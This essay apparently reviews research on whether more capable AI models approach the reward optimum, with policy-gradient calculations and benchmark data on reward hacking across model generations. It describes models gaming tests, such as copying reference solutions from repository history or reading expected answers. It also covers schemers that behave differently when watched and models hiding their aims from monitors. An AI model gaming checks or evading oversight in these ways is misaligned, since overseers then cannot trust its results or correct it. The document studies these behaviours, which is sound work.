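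This measure uses a broader definition than the one used so far. It covers any model that adjusts its behaviour to what it believes graders reward, whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. A schemer under observation would therefore show a large gap, just as a reward-seeker would. Combining the two kinds of test can help distinguish them. A model that had a large grader gap but turned down a believable honest offer would look more like an influence-seeker or a schemer than a plain reward-seeker.

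As with Cursor's workarounds, the motive can't be identified from cheating alone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model hacks its reward through this narrow habit, without having to consider how anyone will grade it.

### Why the fittest motive may not win

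Mallen does not expect dangerously capable AIs to behave in the fittest possible way, because nobody will have optimized their behaviour arbitrarily hard. He thinks many current models finish reinforcement learning without trying certain hacks that would have earned reward, so they stay closer to their pretrained behaviour.

A little algebra shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that on some kind of task a model thinks about how it will be graded in a share p of its attempts. It earns a on average when it does and b when it doesn't, so that

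J = p·a + (1 − p)·b

If p is the only thing training can change, the policy-gradient update moves the log-odds of p in proportion to

p(1 − p)(a − b)

Suppose the advantage of thinking about the grader is 0.02, the difference between the reward-seeker and the craftsman. When the model does it half the time, the expression equals 0.005. When the model does it once in a thousand attempts, the expression equals about 0.00002, so the push is 250 times weaker although the advantage is the same, and if the model never does it, the push is zero.

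The order of events in training can also matter. If graders penalize an AI a few times for a crude hack early on, it may never try a subtler version that would have escaped notice and earned more reward. Mallen finds this dependence on history somewhat plausible, and says his model would be little help in predicting motives if it were important.

He advises treating fitness as evidence that updates a prior, roughly as in Bayesian reasoning. The *prior* is how likely a motive is for reasons other than the behaviour it produces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of the craftsman's motive, the kludge and reward-seeking are 90 : 9 : 1 before reinforcement learning. If training triples the odds of the kludge relative to the craftsman and multiplies those of reward-seeking by ten, the odds become 90 : 27 : 10, or about 71, 21 and 8 per cent. Reward-seeking had the largest boost but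 remains the least likely. If the company applies the same pressure a second time, the odds become 90 : 81 : 100, and reward-seeking leads with about 37 per cent.

In both cases, someone would conclude that the policy is a reward-seeker if they looked only at the optimum, or a craftsman if they looked only at the pretrained model.

Much then depends on the prior. Part of it comes from pretraining, roughly as the persona selection model describes, and Mallen expects that part to shrink as developers optimize behaviour harder. He lists several other considerations that favour different conclusions.

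| Consideration | Which motives it favours |
|---|---|
| One goal for all situations may take fewer parameters to represent | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges |
| A vast number of long-term goals would lead to scheming | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| Habits need less computation than reasoning from a goal | Kludges over both, and fitness-seekers over schemers |
| Training never exercises the part of a schemer that decides when to stop pursuing reward, so that part may wither | Reward-seekers over schemers |
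| Developers can make the intended motives very prominent to the model | Intended motives |

None of these is firm. One reader objected that counting goals proves nothing without an account of what neural networks tend to learn. That is a fair complaint, since a goal can be one of many and still be hard for training to reach.

More training weakens some of these influences but not others. It can overwhelm a prior that favours a less fit motive, as in the 90 : 9 : 1 example. But when two motives earn exactly the same reward, training multiplies their odds by the same amount, so the ratio between them stays where the prior put it, however long training runs. A perfect reward-seeker and a perfect kludge earn the same reward, so even a policy with no optimality gap could be either one.

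*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) works from a similar idea about language models. It treats a model as a weighted mixture of complete policies:

π(y | x) = w₁·π₁(y | x) + w₂·π₂(y | x) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and each w is the weight of one component. If this picture is right, training may mostly shift weight toward high-reward components and leave the components themselves unchanged. The components that earn the most reward on the training tasks may then behave very differently, and perhaps much worse, on other tasks.

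### The case against narrow motives

Mallen gives a reason to doubt that a kludge, or patchwork of habits, will last, even though it might seem the natural guess when many motives earn about the same reward, since it requires the least from training. Each time training introduces a new kind of task, the kludge has no habit for it. If the AI knows which actions would earn reward there, training strengthens whatever part of it acts on that knowledge. A habit gains influence only from the tasks it covers, while a general motive such as fitness-seeking can gain from all of them. He compares this with language models, which learn general patterns more than they memorize particular texts, because a general pattern helps with far more text.

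The argument depends on training offering many kinds of incentive. In the three-policy example, a second habit that covered the ten hidden tests would bring the kludge up to 1,000, leaving no task on which the reward-seeker did better. Mallen thinks it highly plausible that real training offers few enough kinds of incentive for this to happen. If a company used only a reward model and test cases, a kludge might need just one motive for each. One reader also pointed out a weakness in his comparison with language models, since research suggests that larger models may memorize a growing share of their training documents word for word.

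Turner had already considered the point about variety. He accepted that when a system learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, both tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, while each task's own skills are reinforced only by that task. But he added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

The same question came up in a forum discussion about whether AI would seize power to obtain reward. One participant, who defended that prediction as roughly an even bet, granted that optimizing reward doesn't do much better than "various soups of heuristics". Without a clear advantage in score, this participant said, one can't strongly predict which one training will produce unless one makes very uncertain claims about details or takes the limit of optimization. This concession from a defender of the reward hypothesis implies that the confident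 version of the argument needs the limit, which no actual training run reaches.

The same participant was much more skeptical of the craftsman. Doing a task, persuading people that one has done it, and getting reward for it are separate stages, and imperfect graders produce many examples where one happens without another. A model that cares only about the task will lose reward on each of those examples. In the three-policy example, such a model scores 980 while the others score 990 and 1,000, and the gap grows with every faulty test the company adds. So flawed grading is a reason to expect some motive other than the intended one, but it doesn't show that the motive will be reward.

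### What Mallen clarified in 2026

In May 2026 Mallen returned to the model because readers had found it confusing. He stressed that the fittest patterns all produce the same behaviour in training, at least if there is a single best way to behave, and that they are worth telling apart because of what they do afterwards. His main example was reward hacking, where people often see an AI hack its tests and don't ask what motivated it. A single, coherent desire for reward would worry him a good deal, because a more powerful system with that desire would have reason to seek reward in inventive ways, including manipulation. A kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to carry out strategies unlike anything in its training.

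He also said that he should have been clearer that the model omits reflection and culture. He thinks reflection, meaning an AI's own reasoning about its aims, may turn out to be the main source of its motives. Much of what people want comes from cultural evolution rather than selection in the ancestral environment, and he expects something similar once AIs can stay coherent over long periods, keep memories and communicate with one another. Their motives would then keep changing after training, so even a complete account of what the reward selected would describe only the motives they started with.

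## Weighing the ways capability can bring a policy nearer the optimum

A writer can accept that capability and closeness to the optimum are different quantities and still argue that the first tends to bring the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did so in a short reference entry. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, consider agents that are "cognitively powerful" enough to affect whether humanity survives, and ask how likely it is that strong, general optimization pressures have shaped them. They give two routes from power to optimization:

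1. The practical ways of producing such an agent tend to apply strong and general pressure, so most agents this powerful will already have been through it.
2. An agent that became powerful without such pressure would afterwards apply it to itself.

Either route would be enough, so a critic has to rule out both. Yudkowsky put the probability at 75 per cent, and the entry describes a case in which the thesis would fail. Somebody gets a powerful intelligence by running known algorithms with a great deal of computing power, then manages to stop it from modifying itself or creating other agents. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, another entry on Arbital, the reference website that carried the thesis, describes how this might happen. The builders might run something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computers, use it to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, and have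 people watch its processes continuously. This second entry leaves open whether such a system could be the first to reach a decisive level of power, since that depends on how much capability self-modification would add.

### What "optimized" was supposed to mean

Yudkowsky made a related argument about consistency. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can be led to pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. He argued that sufficiently strong and general optimization should remove such losses wherever a better alternative takes little computation to find, until people can no longer predict a loss in advance. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that any behaviour can be described as maximizing some *utility function* (a score assigned to outcomes), so the argument doesn't rule out any behaviour by an intelligent agent. Richard Ngo mostly sided with Shah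 in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), though he later lost confidence in the definitions he used there.

In the comments under Ngo's post, Shah interpreted Yudkowsky as believing that if we know an agent is intelligent, we can infer that it maximizes expected utility. Wei Dai replied that Yudkowsky had explicitly disclaimed this, and that Shah had missed the distinction between "cognitively powerful" and "highly optimized". Shah agreed that Yudkowsky had made the distinction but wasn't sure what it was meant to capture. He said he would still bet at even odds that he had the gist of Yudkowsky's view, and that the belief was common in the field whether or not Yudkowsky held it. If a specialist can confuse the two terms when the author has defined them separately, less careful readers probably do too.

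The meaning of "optimized" was also unclear. One participant would have given the thesis more than 95 per cent, reasoning that nobody finds a powerful agent by chance. But the same person thought Yudkowsky's counterexample fitted the thesis, because known algorithms are already highly optimized, as Dijkstra's algorithm is for finding shortest paths. Under Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, a reader considered several meanings of "general" pressure, including pressure along many dimensions and pressure toward being a general optimizer. The reader also doubted the first route, since a powerful AI designed only for limited tasks might never have been under such pressure.

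Whether today's language models count as highly optimized depends on the definition. They resemble the counterexample in that they are known algorithms run with enormous computing power, but they are also highly optimized in the ordinary sense, because they have gone through a huge number of training updates. On either definition, the thesis is about what has happened to an agent. It concludes that powerful agents will be *optimized for* something, and showing that they are *optimal for* it would take a further argument.

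In trying to repair the consistency argument, Dai suggested that an optimization process tends to detect and fix behaviour that is a clear loss by its own measure. In reinforcement learning, that means lost reward, so strong optimization pressure should remove failures that often reduce reward and that training can easily improve on. It gives much less assurance about rare failures. KataGo was trained under very strong optimization pressure and still lost to a trick that a human could learn.

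### How skill can lead to reward

Foresight is the most important candidate mechanism for the first route. A system that can work out what a grader would accept doesn't have to find it by chance, which weakens Turner's point about exploration. Højmark and colleagues expect models to discover reward-seeking more readily as they become more situationally aware, meaning better informed about what they are and how people train and test them. They expect this "even at fixed RL compute", that is, without additional reinforcement learning. If they are right, abilities gained in pretraining can draw a model toward its reward optimum.

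Some direct evidence suggests that models already think about the grader often enough for training to act on it. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so some of its reward had depended on that representation.

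How much foresight helps a policy depends on how accurate its predictions are. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment would rank them in the opposite order. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. Suppose a coding model believes that its grader runs only the visible tests, when it also runs hidden ones. Planning will then lead the model to a shortcut that gets less reward than honest work would have. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while avoiding a relaxed version of the problem. This is a reason to trust foresight more for a shortcut inside one programming task than for a long scheme to take over the reward signal, since no training episode has ever corrected the model's predictions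 about such a scheme.

Variety in training is a second mechanism, because it favours general motives over narrow habits. Højmark and colleagues apply this to reward, describing tracking the grader's preferences as a general strategy that scores well across many environments. They expect continued reinforcement learning to make models more likely to find it.

Harder tasks are also harder to grade. A few tests can check a function that sorts a list, but testing whether a large program is well designed is much more difficult. Højmark and colleagues point out that when the grader is flawed, a reward-seeker pursues what looks correct at the expense of what is correct. Developers give harder tasks to more capable models, so these models tend to work in areas where what looks correct more often differs from what is correct.

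The last mechanism is learning within an attempt, as the lever-switching network did with its weights fixed. Capability matters here because a small network may be too small to implement a learning procedure. A coding model that can run tests and read the results gets a similar signal in the middle of a task, and could adjust to a grader it did not encounter in training. But the network learned to adapt only because the levers kept swapping, and where the same behaviour always earns the reward, a fixed habit does just as well.

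### A model with two options

These mechanisms all push toward the optimum, but capability also has an effect that works against them, and a small calculation can compare the two. Suppose a coding model faces one kind of task and has two ways to respond. It can exploit a flaw in the tests, which always earns a reward of 1, or it can make an honest attempt, which earns p on average. (In this section p stands for the value of honest work.) The model chooses the exploit with probability q, so its return is

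J = q · 1 + (1 − q) · p = p + q(1 − p)

The best possible return is 1, which the model gets by always using the exploit. The optimality gap is therefore (1 − q)(1 − p).

Let a single adjustable number θ determine how often the model picks the exploit:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, q is one half. When θ is −4.6, q is about one in a hundred, and when θ is −13.8, it is about one in a million. The slope of this curve is q(1 − q), so the policy gradient has the same form as it did for the model that sometimes thinks about how it will be graded:

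dJ/dθ = q(1 − q)(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p is the advantage of cheating over honest work. It is 0.6 for a model whose honest attempts earn 0.4, and 0.05 for a more skilled model whose honest attempts earn 0.95. At the same q, the push toward the exploit is therefore twelve times weaker for the more skilled model. Skill at honest work protects against cheating by leaving less to gain from it.

The factor q has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. Suppose the exploit has three steps: finding the test file, reading the expected answers, and writing code that returns them. A model without foresight takes each step by chance one time in a hundred, so it completes all three one time in a million. A model with foresight thinks of the whole plan one time in a hundred and then carries it out. Its starting q is ten thousand times as high, even though it is no more inclined to cheat at any single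 step.

To see how much this matters, follow q through training. With step size α, θ rises by α times the gradient at each update, and q changes by q(1 − q) times the change in θ. On average,

change in q per update ≈ α(1 − p) · q²(1 − q)²

As long as q is small, this means that 1/q falls by about α(1 − p) per update. Starting from q₀, the exploit therefore needs roughly

1 / (α · (1 − p) · q₀) updates

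before it becomes common. The table gives the fuller calculation, with α set to 1, for the number of updates until the model uses the exploit half the time.

| Starting frequency of the exploit | Honest work earns 0.4 | Honest work earns 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.7 million | 20 million |
| One in a hundred | 180 | 2,200 |

Raising honest skill from 0.4 to 0.95 delays the takeover by a factor of twelve. Raising the starting frequency of cheating from one in a million to one in a hundred speeds it up by a factor of about 9,200. A model with both changes reaches the halfway point about 770 times sooner than the weaker model. The numbers are invented, but the formula doesn't depend on them. The time to takeover depends on the product of the starting frequency and the advantage of cheating, so a twelvefold rise in the frequency, from one in a million to twelve in a million, is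 enough to cancel the benefit of the extra skill.

The optimality gap would mislead anyone monitoring these models. Early in training, when neither cheats much, the gap is about 0.6 for the weaker model and about 0.05 for the more skilled one. The skilled model is far closer to the optimal score only because its honest work scores well, not because it uses the exploit more, as the optimal policy would.

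The results of Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, support the same pattern with fewer simplifications. They study *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options with noisy rewards. They prove that the basic policy-gradient method ends up choosing the best option almost surely, even with a constant step size and with no special encouragement to explore. This is about the strongest mathematical support that the inference can call on, since it holds however rare the best option was at first. But they also prove that in some cases the learner stays at least nine-tenths of the way short of the best option's advantage for a period proportional to

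1 / (reward gap × starting probability of the best option)

The reward gap here is the difference between the best option and the second best, which is 1 − p in the two-option model. In their simulations with ten options, the learner spent long periods on a plateau when the best option started at a probability of 0.02 or 0.03. Unexpectedly, measuring reward against the running average made learning from such a start even slower. The learner mostly picks a mediocre option, so the average settles near that option's reward, and when the learner happens to try the best option, that option's probability rises only slightly.

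A real comparison gives some idea of how far training can move q. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a variant that went through more reinforcement learning, on tool-use tasks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. In the two-option model, θ would have risen from about −5.1 to −1.8, making the odds of an exploit about 27 times as high. The models belong to one family, so a difference in pretraining is unlikely to explain the gap. *EvalSafetyGap* still draws no conclusion about the general effect of scale from such comparisons, because "reward hacking" covers several different mechanisms and the rates depend heavily on the tasks. The rates also do not show whether R1-Zero cheats more because training rewarded exploits directly or because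 it became better at spotting them.

### What the two-option model leaves out

The model treats p as fixed, but developers choose the tasks. Cursor replaced problems that its model had mastered with harder ones. If a company does this throughout training, honest work might keep earning about 0.4 however skilled the model becomes, which would remove the twelvefold protection. The improvement in foresight would remain, so the company would move from 1.7 million updates to 180 in the table.

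Monitoring has the opposite effect. Suppose the developers catch the exploit in a fraction c of attempts and give those attempts no reward. The exploit is then worth 1 − c, and the push on θ becomes q(1 − q)(1 − c − p). If they catch one exploit in ten, the weaker model still has an advantage of 0.5 from cheating, but the skilled model's advantage is −0.05, so training now pushes the skilled model away from the exploit. Modest monitoring can therefore reverse the pressure on a model that does honest work well, unless the model also learns to avoid getting caught.

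The formula for the push also averages over every response the model might give, whereas real training uses only a sample. If a run includes 100,000 attempts at this kind of task, an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing. Otherwise, training has nothing to strengthen. At a starting frequency of one in a hundred, the exploit appears about a thousand times. Foresight therefore affects whether the exploit appears in training as well as how quickly it spreads.

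With more than two options, training may first move toward the wrong one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options, where the worst starts at a probability of 0.94. When the best option starts at 0.05 and the second best at 0.01, the learner is close to the optimum after 100 updates. When those two starting probabilities are swapped, the second-best option gains at first, the probability of the best one falls, and the learner needs more than 7,000 updates to escape. For a coding model, the second-best option might be a crude habit such as skipping difficult tests. If the model already has this habit, it can grow before a more thorough exploit does, and for a long time the model will look like a collection of crude habits.

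Learning can take much longer on tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs a chain of situations in which the learner has to master some before the best action pays off in others. Until then, the best action in a later situation becomes less and less likely and remains the least likely of the three available, even though the learner computes every update exactly. An elaborate exploit can have this structure, since a half-finished scheme may earn no reward. A model that plans the whole scheme would avoid some of the delay, which is another reason to expect foresight to matter more as tasks get longer.

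The two-option model also assumes that the policy chooses between cheating and honest work in advance. A capable model could instead make an honest attempt, run the tests, and use the exploit only if they fail. This policy always gets the full reward, just like one that cheats every time. A model whose honest work succeeds 40 per cent of the time would cheat in 60 per cent of its attempts, and one whose honest work succeeds 95 per cent of the time would cheat in 5 per cent. The number of exploits would fall as skill rose, even though both policies are optimal and cheat whenever honest work fails. Testers would learn more by measuring how often a model cheats after an honest attempt has failed.

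None of this shows what motivates the policy, because the arithmetic is the same whether the exploit spreads through a narrow habit or a general interest in reward.

### Systems that work on themselves

In the two-option model, θ changes only when a training step changes it. Yudkowsky's second route concerns systems that change themselves, and he thought it was harder to block than the first. Arbital's entry on known algorithms explains why a simple ban on self-modification may fail. People can't rewrite their own brain functions, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic in a way their brains didn't. An AI that would prefer to think differently might similarly build tools for itself, and even constant supervision could miss some cases.

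A commenter on that entry saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems that do AI design. By that standard, the coding agents that help with AI research are already part of the second route. Someone replied that one could define gradient descent as a network "improving itself", but that this doesn't change the algorithm so much that people stop understanding it. They were concerned with a later stage, when AI systems design algorithms that the systems' makers can't understand.

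Suppose the second route does hold. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the need for consistency does push agents toward pursuing goals. But self-optimization would serve the system's own goals, which needn't include training reward. The kludge from the three-policy example scored 990 with the help of a habit of copying listed answers. If it examined itself and decided that the habit got in the way of writing correct code, it would drop the habit and score 980, becoming more coherent but moving further from the reward optimum. If it decided instead that everything it did was for the sake of the score, it would become the reward-seeker, which scores 1,000.

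Some of what models write about themselves hints at the second possibility. In one transcript from the o3 training run, which Højmark and colleagues acknowledge they cherry-picked, the model lists evaluators and graders as its final priority, ahead of the user's instructions. The transcript illustrates what such reasoning might look like, but not how common it is.

Consistency doesn't determine which way the process would go. Ngo noted that no theorem about coherent preferences requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. One commenter answered that an agent that could foresee its future self wanting something else would do better to bargain with that self now and merge the two sets of goals. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* argues that when strong goals act on every part of a mind, a feature lasts only if something actively maintains it.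 Goals that protect themselves would then outlast goals that don't. A desire for high scores might survive this, but so might any other goal that the system defends.

Even the strongest defender of the reward hypothesis in the discussion of Turner's essay, a contributor who had researched dopamine, expected an AI's other motives to come into play while it planned how to secure a lifetime of reward. The AI would first have to make sure nothing could interrupt that reward, which would take a great deal of planning. Its other motives would include concern for people if it had any.

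## Checking the inference against successive AI models

Companies now release stronger models every few months, so readers can check the inference against the record of successive models. If greater capability brings a policy closer to the best possible score, two trends should appear there.

If newer models are closer to fully optimized, their mistakes should be more systematic. A weak policy fails in many different ways, but a policy close to the optimum of a flawed reward fails mainly where the reward departs from what the developers wanted, and in the same way every time. Reward hacking should also become more common and more deliberate, since the highest-scoring policy uses every hack that increases its reward.

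A falling rate of reward hacking wouldn't refute the inference by itself. As the two-option model showed, a policy that cheats only after an honest attempt has failed will cheat less as its skill grows, even if it is optimal throughout. A model that stopped cheating on tasks it can't do honestly would be harder to reconcile with the inference.

### Are the errors of stronger models more systematic?

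Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the prediction about errors. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error with a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. At an error-incoherence of 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, as a competent system with the wrong goal might. At 1, all of its error is scatter, which Hägele and colleagues liken to industrial accidents.

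If a coding model passes a unit test in 80 per cent of its attempts, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, its average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.2. Its average score is 0.8, so bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. The variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and error-incoherence is 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8. With only one test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that improves from passing 20 per cent of the time to 80 per cent becomes four times as incoherent by this measure, whatever causes its remaining failures. Over many tests, error-incoherence can also fall, if the stronger model's only remaining failures are on tests it never passes.

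Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error version for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. They used a version based on KL divergence for multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which tests advanced science, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also used a set of questions about AI safety. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

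The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning for all the models and types of task when the researchers sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them. Hard questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Telling models to think for longer slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini made the variance inversely proportional to the number averaged and left the bias unchanged.

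The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more systematic as the models grew, which is what the inference predicts. On the hardest questions they became less systematic, though this trend was noisy.

The researchers also trained their own transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function was a bowl in several dimensions:

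f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. The bowl curved 50 times as sharply in its steepest direction as in its shallowest, which makes the bottom harder to reach. A hand-written optimizer produced many descents, and the transformers learned to predict its next step from its current position, with the numbers written as digits. The transformers then had to make whole descents by themselves, starting each step from the position they had just predicted.

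Larger transformers got closer to the bottom. Their bias fell much faster than their variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was scatter. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. This is evidence against picturing a capable system as a flawless optimizer with the wrong goal. But the evidence is limited, because the transformers were trained on only one goal and had no opportunity to acquire a different one.

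### The dispute over what incoherence means

RobertM, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, though it would hardly ever be wrong, while a broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argued that the small transformers' high bias came from a lack of ability and wasn't evidence of a wrong goal.

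A commenter on the critique pointed out that the best strategy is often random. An optimal rock-paper-scissors player would score as highly incoherent by this measure, so in games like this, a high incoherence score isn't evidence that a policy is far from optimal.

RobertM thought the results on model size weighed somewhat against the paper's emphasis. In one experiment with Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. One of the researchers replied, agreeing with some of the criticism. They proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results implied for superintelligent systems.

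Another critic accepted that long reasoning correlates with incoherence but thought the experiments left the cause open. On many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning may justify more of the answer options than a short chain can. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whichever model answered them. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

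Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied to RobertM that error-incoherence rose robustly with intelligence in two of the three settings. This is accurate, but neither of those two tested a working language model. One used transformers trained on the bowl. The other was a survey in which some people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The third setting did use language models, and its results were mixed. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

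Sohl-Dickstein wrote that a model trained until it made no errors would be a perfect optimizer, but it would also match its training goal perfectly. He is interested in how a powerful model fails when it is still short of perfect, and he expects measured trends in small systems to answer that better than thought experiments. RobertM thought these measurements offered almost no evidence about superintelligent systems, because a model hiding its aims could look friendly and inconsistent for as long as anyone was measuring it.

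One commenter argued that a system that was good at pursuing goals but had learned the wrong one should fail consistently, so mostly inconsistent errors are slight evidence against a model being such a system. The same commenter called the study "extremely weak evidence" that advanced AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming, which seems fair. Errors did not reliably become more systematic as models improved, so the confident prediction that they would was wrong on these models.

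The study did not test the case that matters most for the inference, in which the reward itself is flawed. Hägele and colleagues say that they don't think their tasks had meaningful flaws of that kind. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what developers intended

They worry that if the objective is badly specified, its deviation from the intended one will account for most of the remaining error as greater capability drives the other errors towards zero. This is a conditional form of the inference. The best place to look for this pattern is in tasks that a model can pass without doing the intended work.

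### Reward hacking from one release to the next

The most direct comparison between generations comes from the data company Scale AI. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed the automatic checks of five benchmarks. They used language models as judges to look for passes that the AI hadn't earned. To confirm reward hacking, the judges needed evidence that there was a specific way around the test, that the AI chose it knowingly, and that it was relevant to the grade. Two of the researchers also labelled 39 attempts by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the judges' verdicts matched theirs on all 31.

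Each rate below is the share of passed tasks on which at least one passing attempt involved a confirmed hack. SWE-Bench Pro consists of software problems, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks.

| Benchmark and developer | Earlier model | Next model compared | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
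| Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | 1% (GPT-5.5) | 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The record up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fits the inference well. The hacks were deliberate by the judges' definition, and the newer models found opportunities to hack that the older ones had missed. Of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 passed, Fable 5 alone hacked 25 and Opus 4.7 alone hacked one. Of those that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, GPT-5.6 Sol alone hacked 70 and GPT-5.1 alone hacked one.

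The rates then fell sharply with Fable 5.1, which passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5. Fable 5 had hacked 12 of those 13, so the newer model apparently went without points that its predecessor had taken. As with the Go programs, a better-scoring policy sets a minimum for the optimality gap. Fable 5.1 is therefore at least 13 tasks short of the best possible score on the benchmark's own checks, and further from that optimum than Fable 5.

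GPT-6 Astra passed only eight fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet none of Sol's 71 confirmed hacks remained. Astra must have passed most of those 71 tasks without a confirmed hack, as one would expect if greater skill had left it less reason to cheat.

Both readings depend on the models having equal opportunities to cheat, which Luo and colleagues didn't standardize. Most of the decline was in one type of hack, in which a model finds the reference solution in the project's stored history. Across the five benchmarks, these cases fell from 33 to 7 between the two Anthropic models and from 84 to 1 between the two OpenAI models. If the later runs blocked access to that history, the newer models may have had less chance to cheat, so the researchers don't credit the decline to better alignment.

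### Other measurements of the same trend

Other evaluators mostly found less hacking in stronger models. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, hacking fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. But OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked at a higher rate on the ambiguous problems, though there were only nine of these. *EvilGenie* could not rule out that hacking had merely moved to harder tasks. The two-option model would predict this shift in a policy that cheats when honest work fails.

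*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports success rates alongside exploit rates. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5 per cent of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 86.2 per cent, and neither used an exploit. GPT-4o succeeded on 79.5 per cent and used exploits on 0.9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview succeeded on 76.1 per cent and used exploits on 0.8 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate in the set, at 13.9 per cent, so the amount and kind of reinforcement learning seem to matter more here than general skill.

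*SpecBench* (2026) lets coding agents see one set of tests, hides a second set, and measures the reward-hacking gap, which is the difference between the two scores. Weak and strong models alike scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models, as roughly judged by their MMLU scores, had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some gap. Someone who knew only the visible scores would have concluded that every model was near-optimal, and would have learned almost nothing about which was the most capable.

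Hacking rates also depend heavily on how easy the hack is. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played Wordle while a solution was available at six levels of difficulty, from obvious to very well hidden. Hacking fell steadily as the solution became harder to reach. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, hacked in every attempt at the easiest level and in none at the other five. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4 per cent of the time on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another. A model's hacking rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test that produced it, and comparisons between generations are useful only when the tests are the same.

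Anthropic's own tests allow some comparisons of that kind. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 hacked 31.6 per cent of a set of computer-use tasks even when instructed not to, and Sonnet 4.6 hacked 20.6 per cent. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls the company's most capable frontier model to that date, hacked far fewer, at 3.8 per cent.

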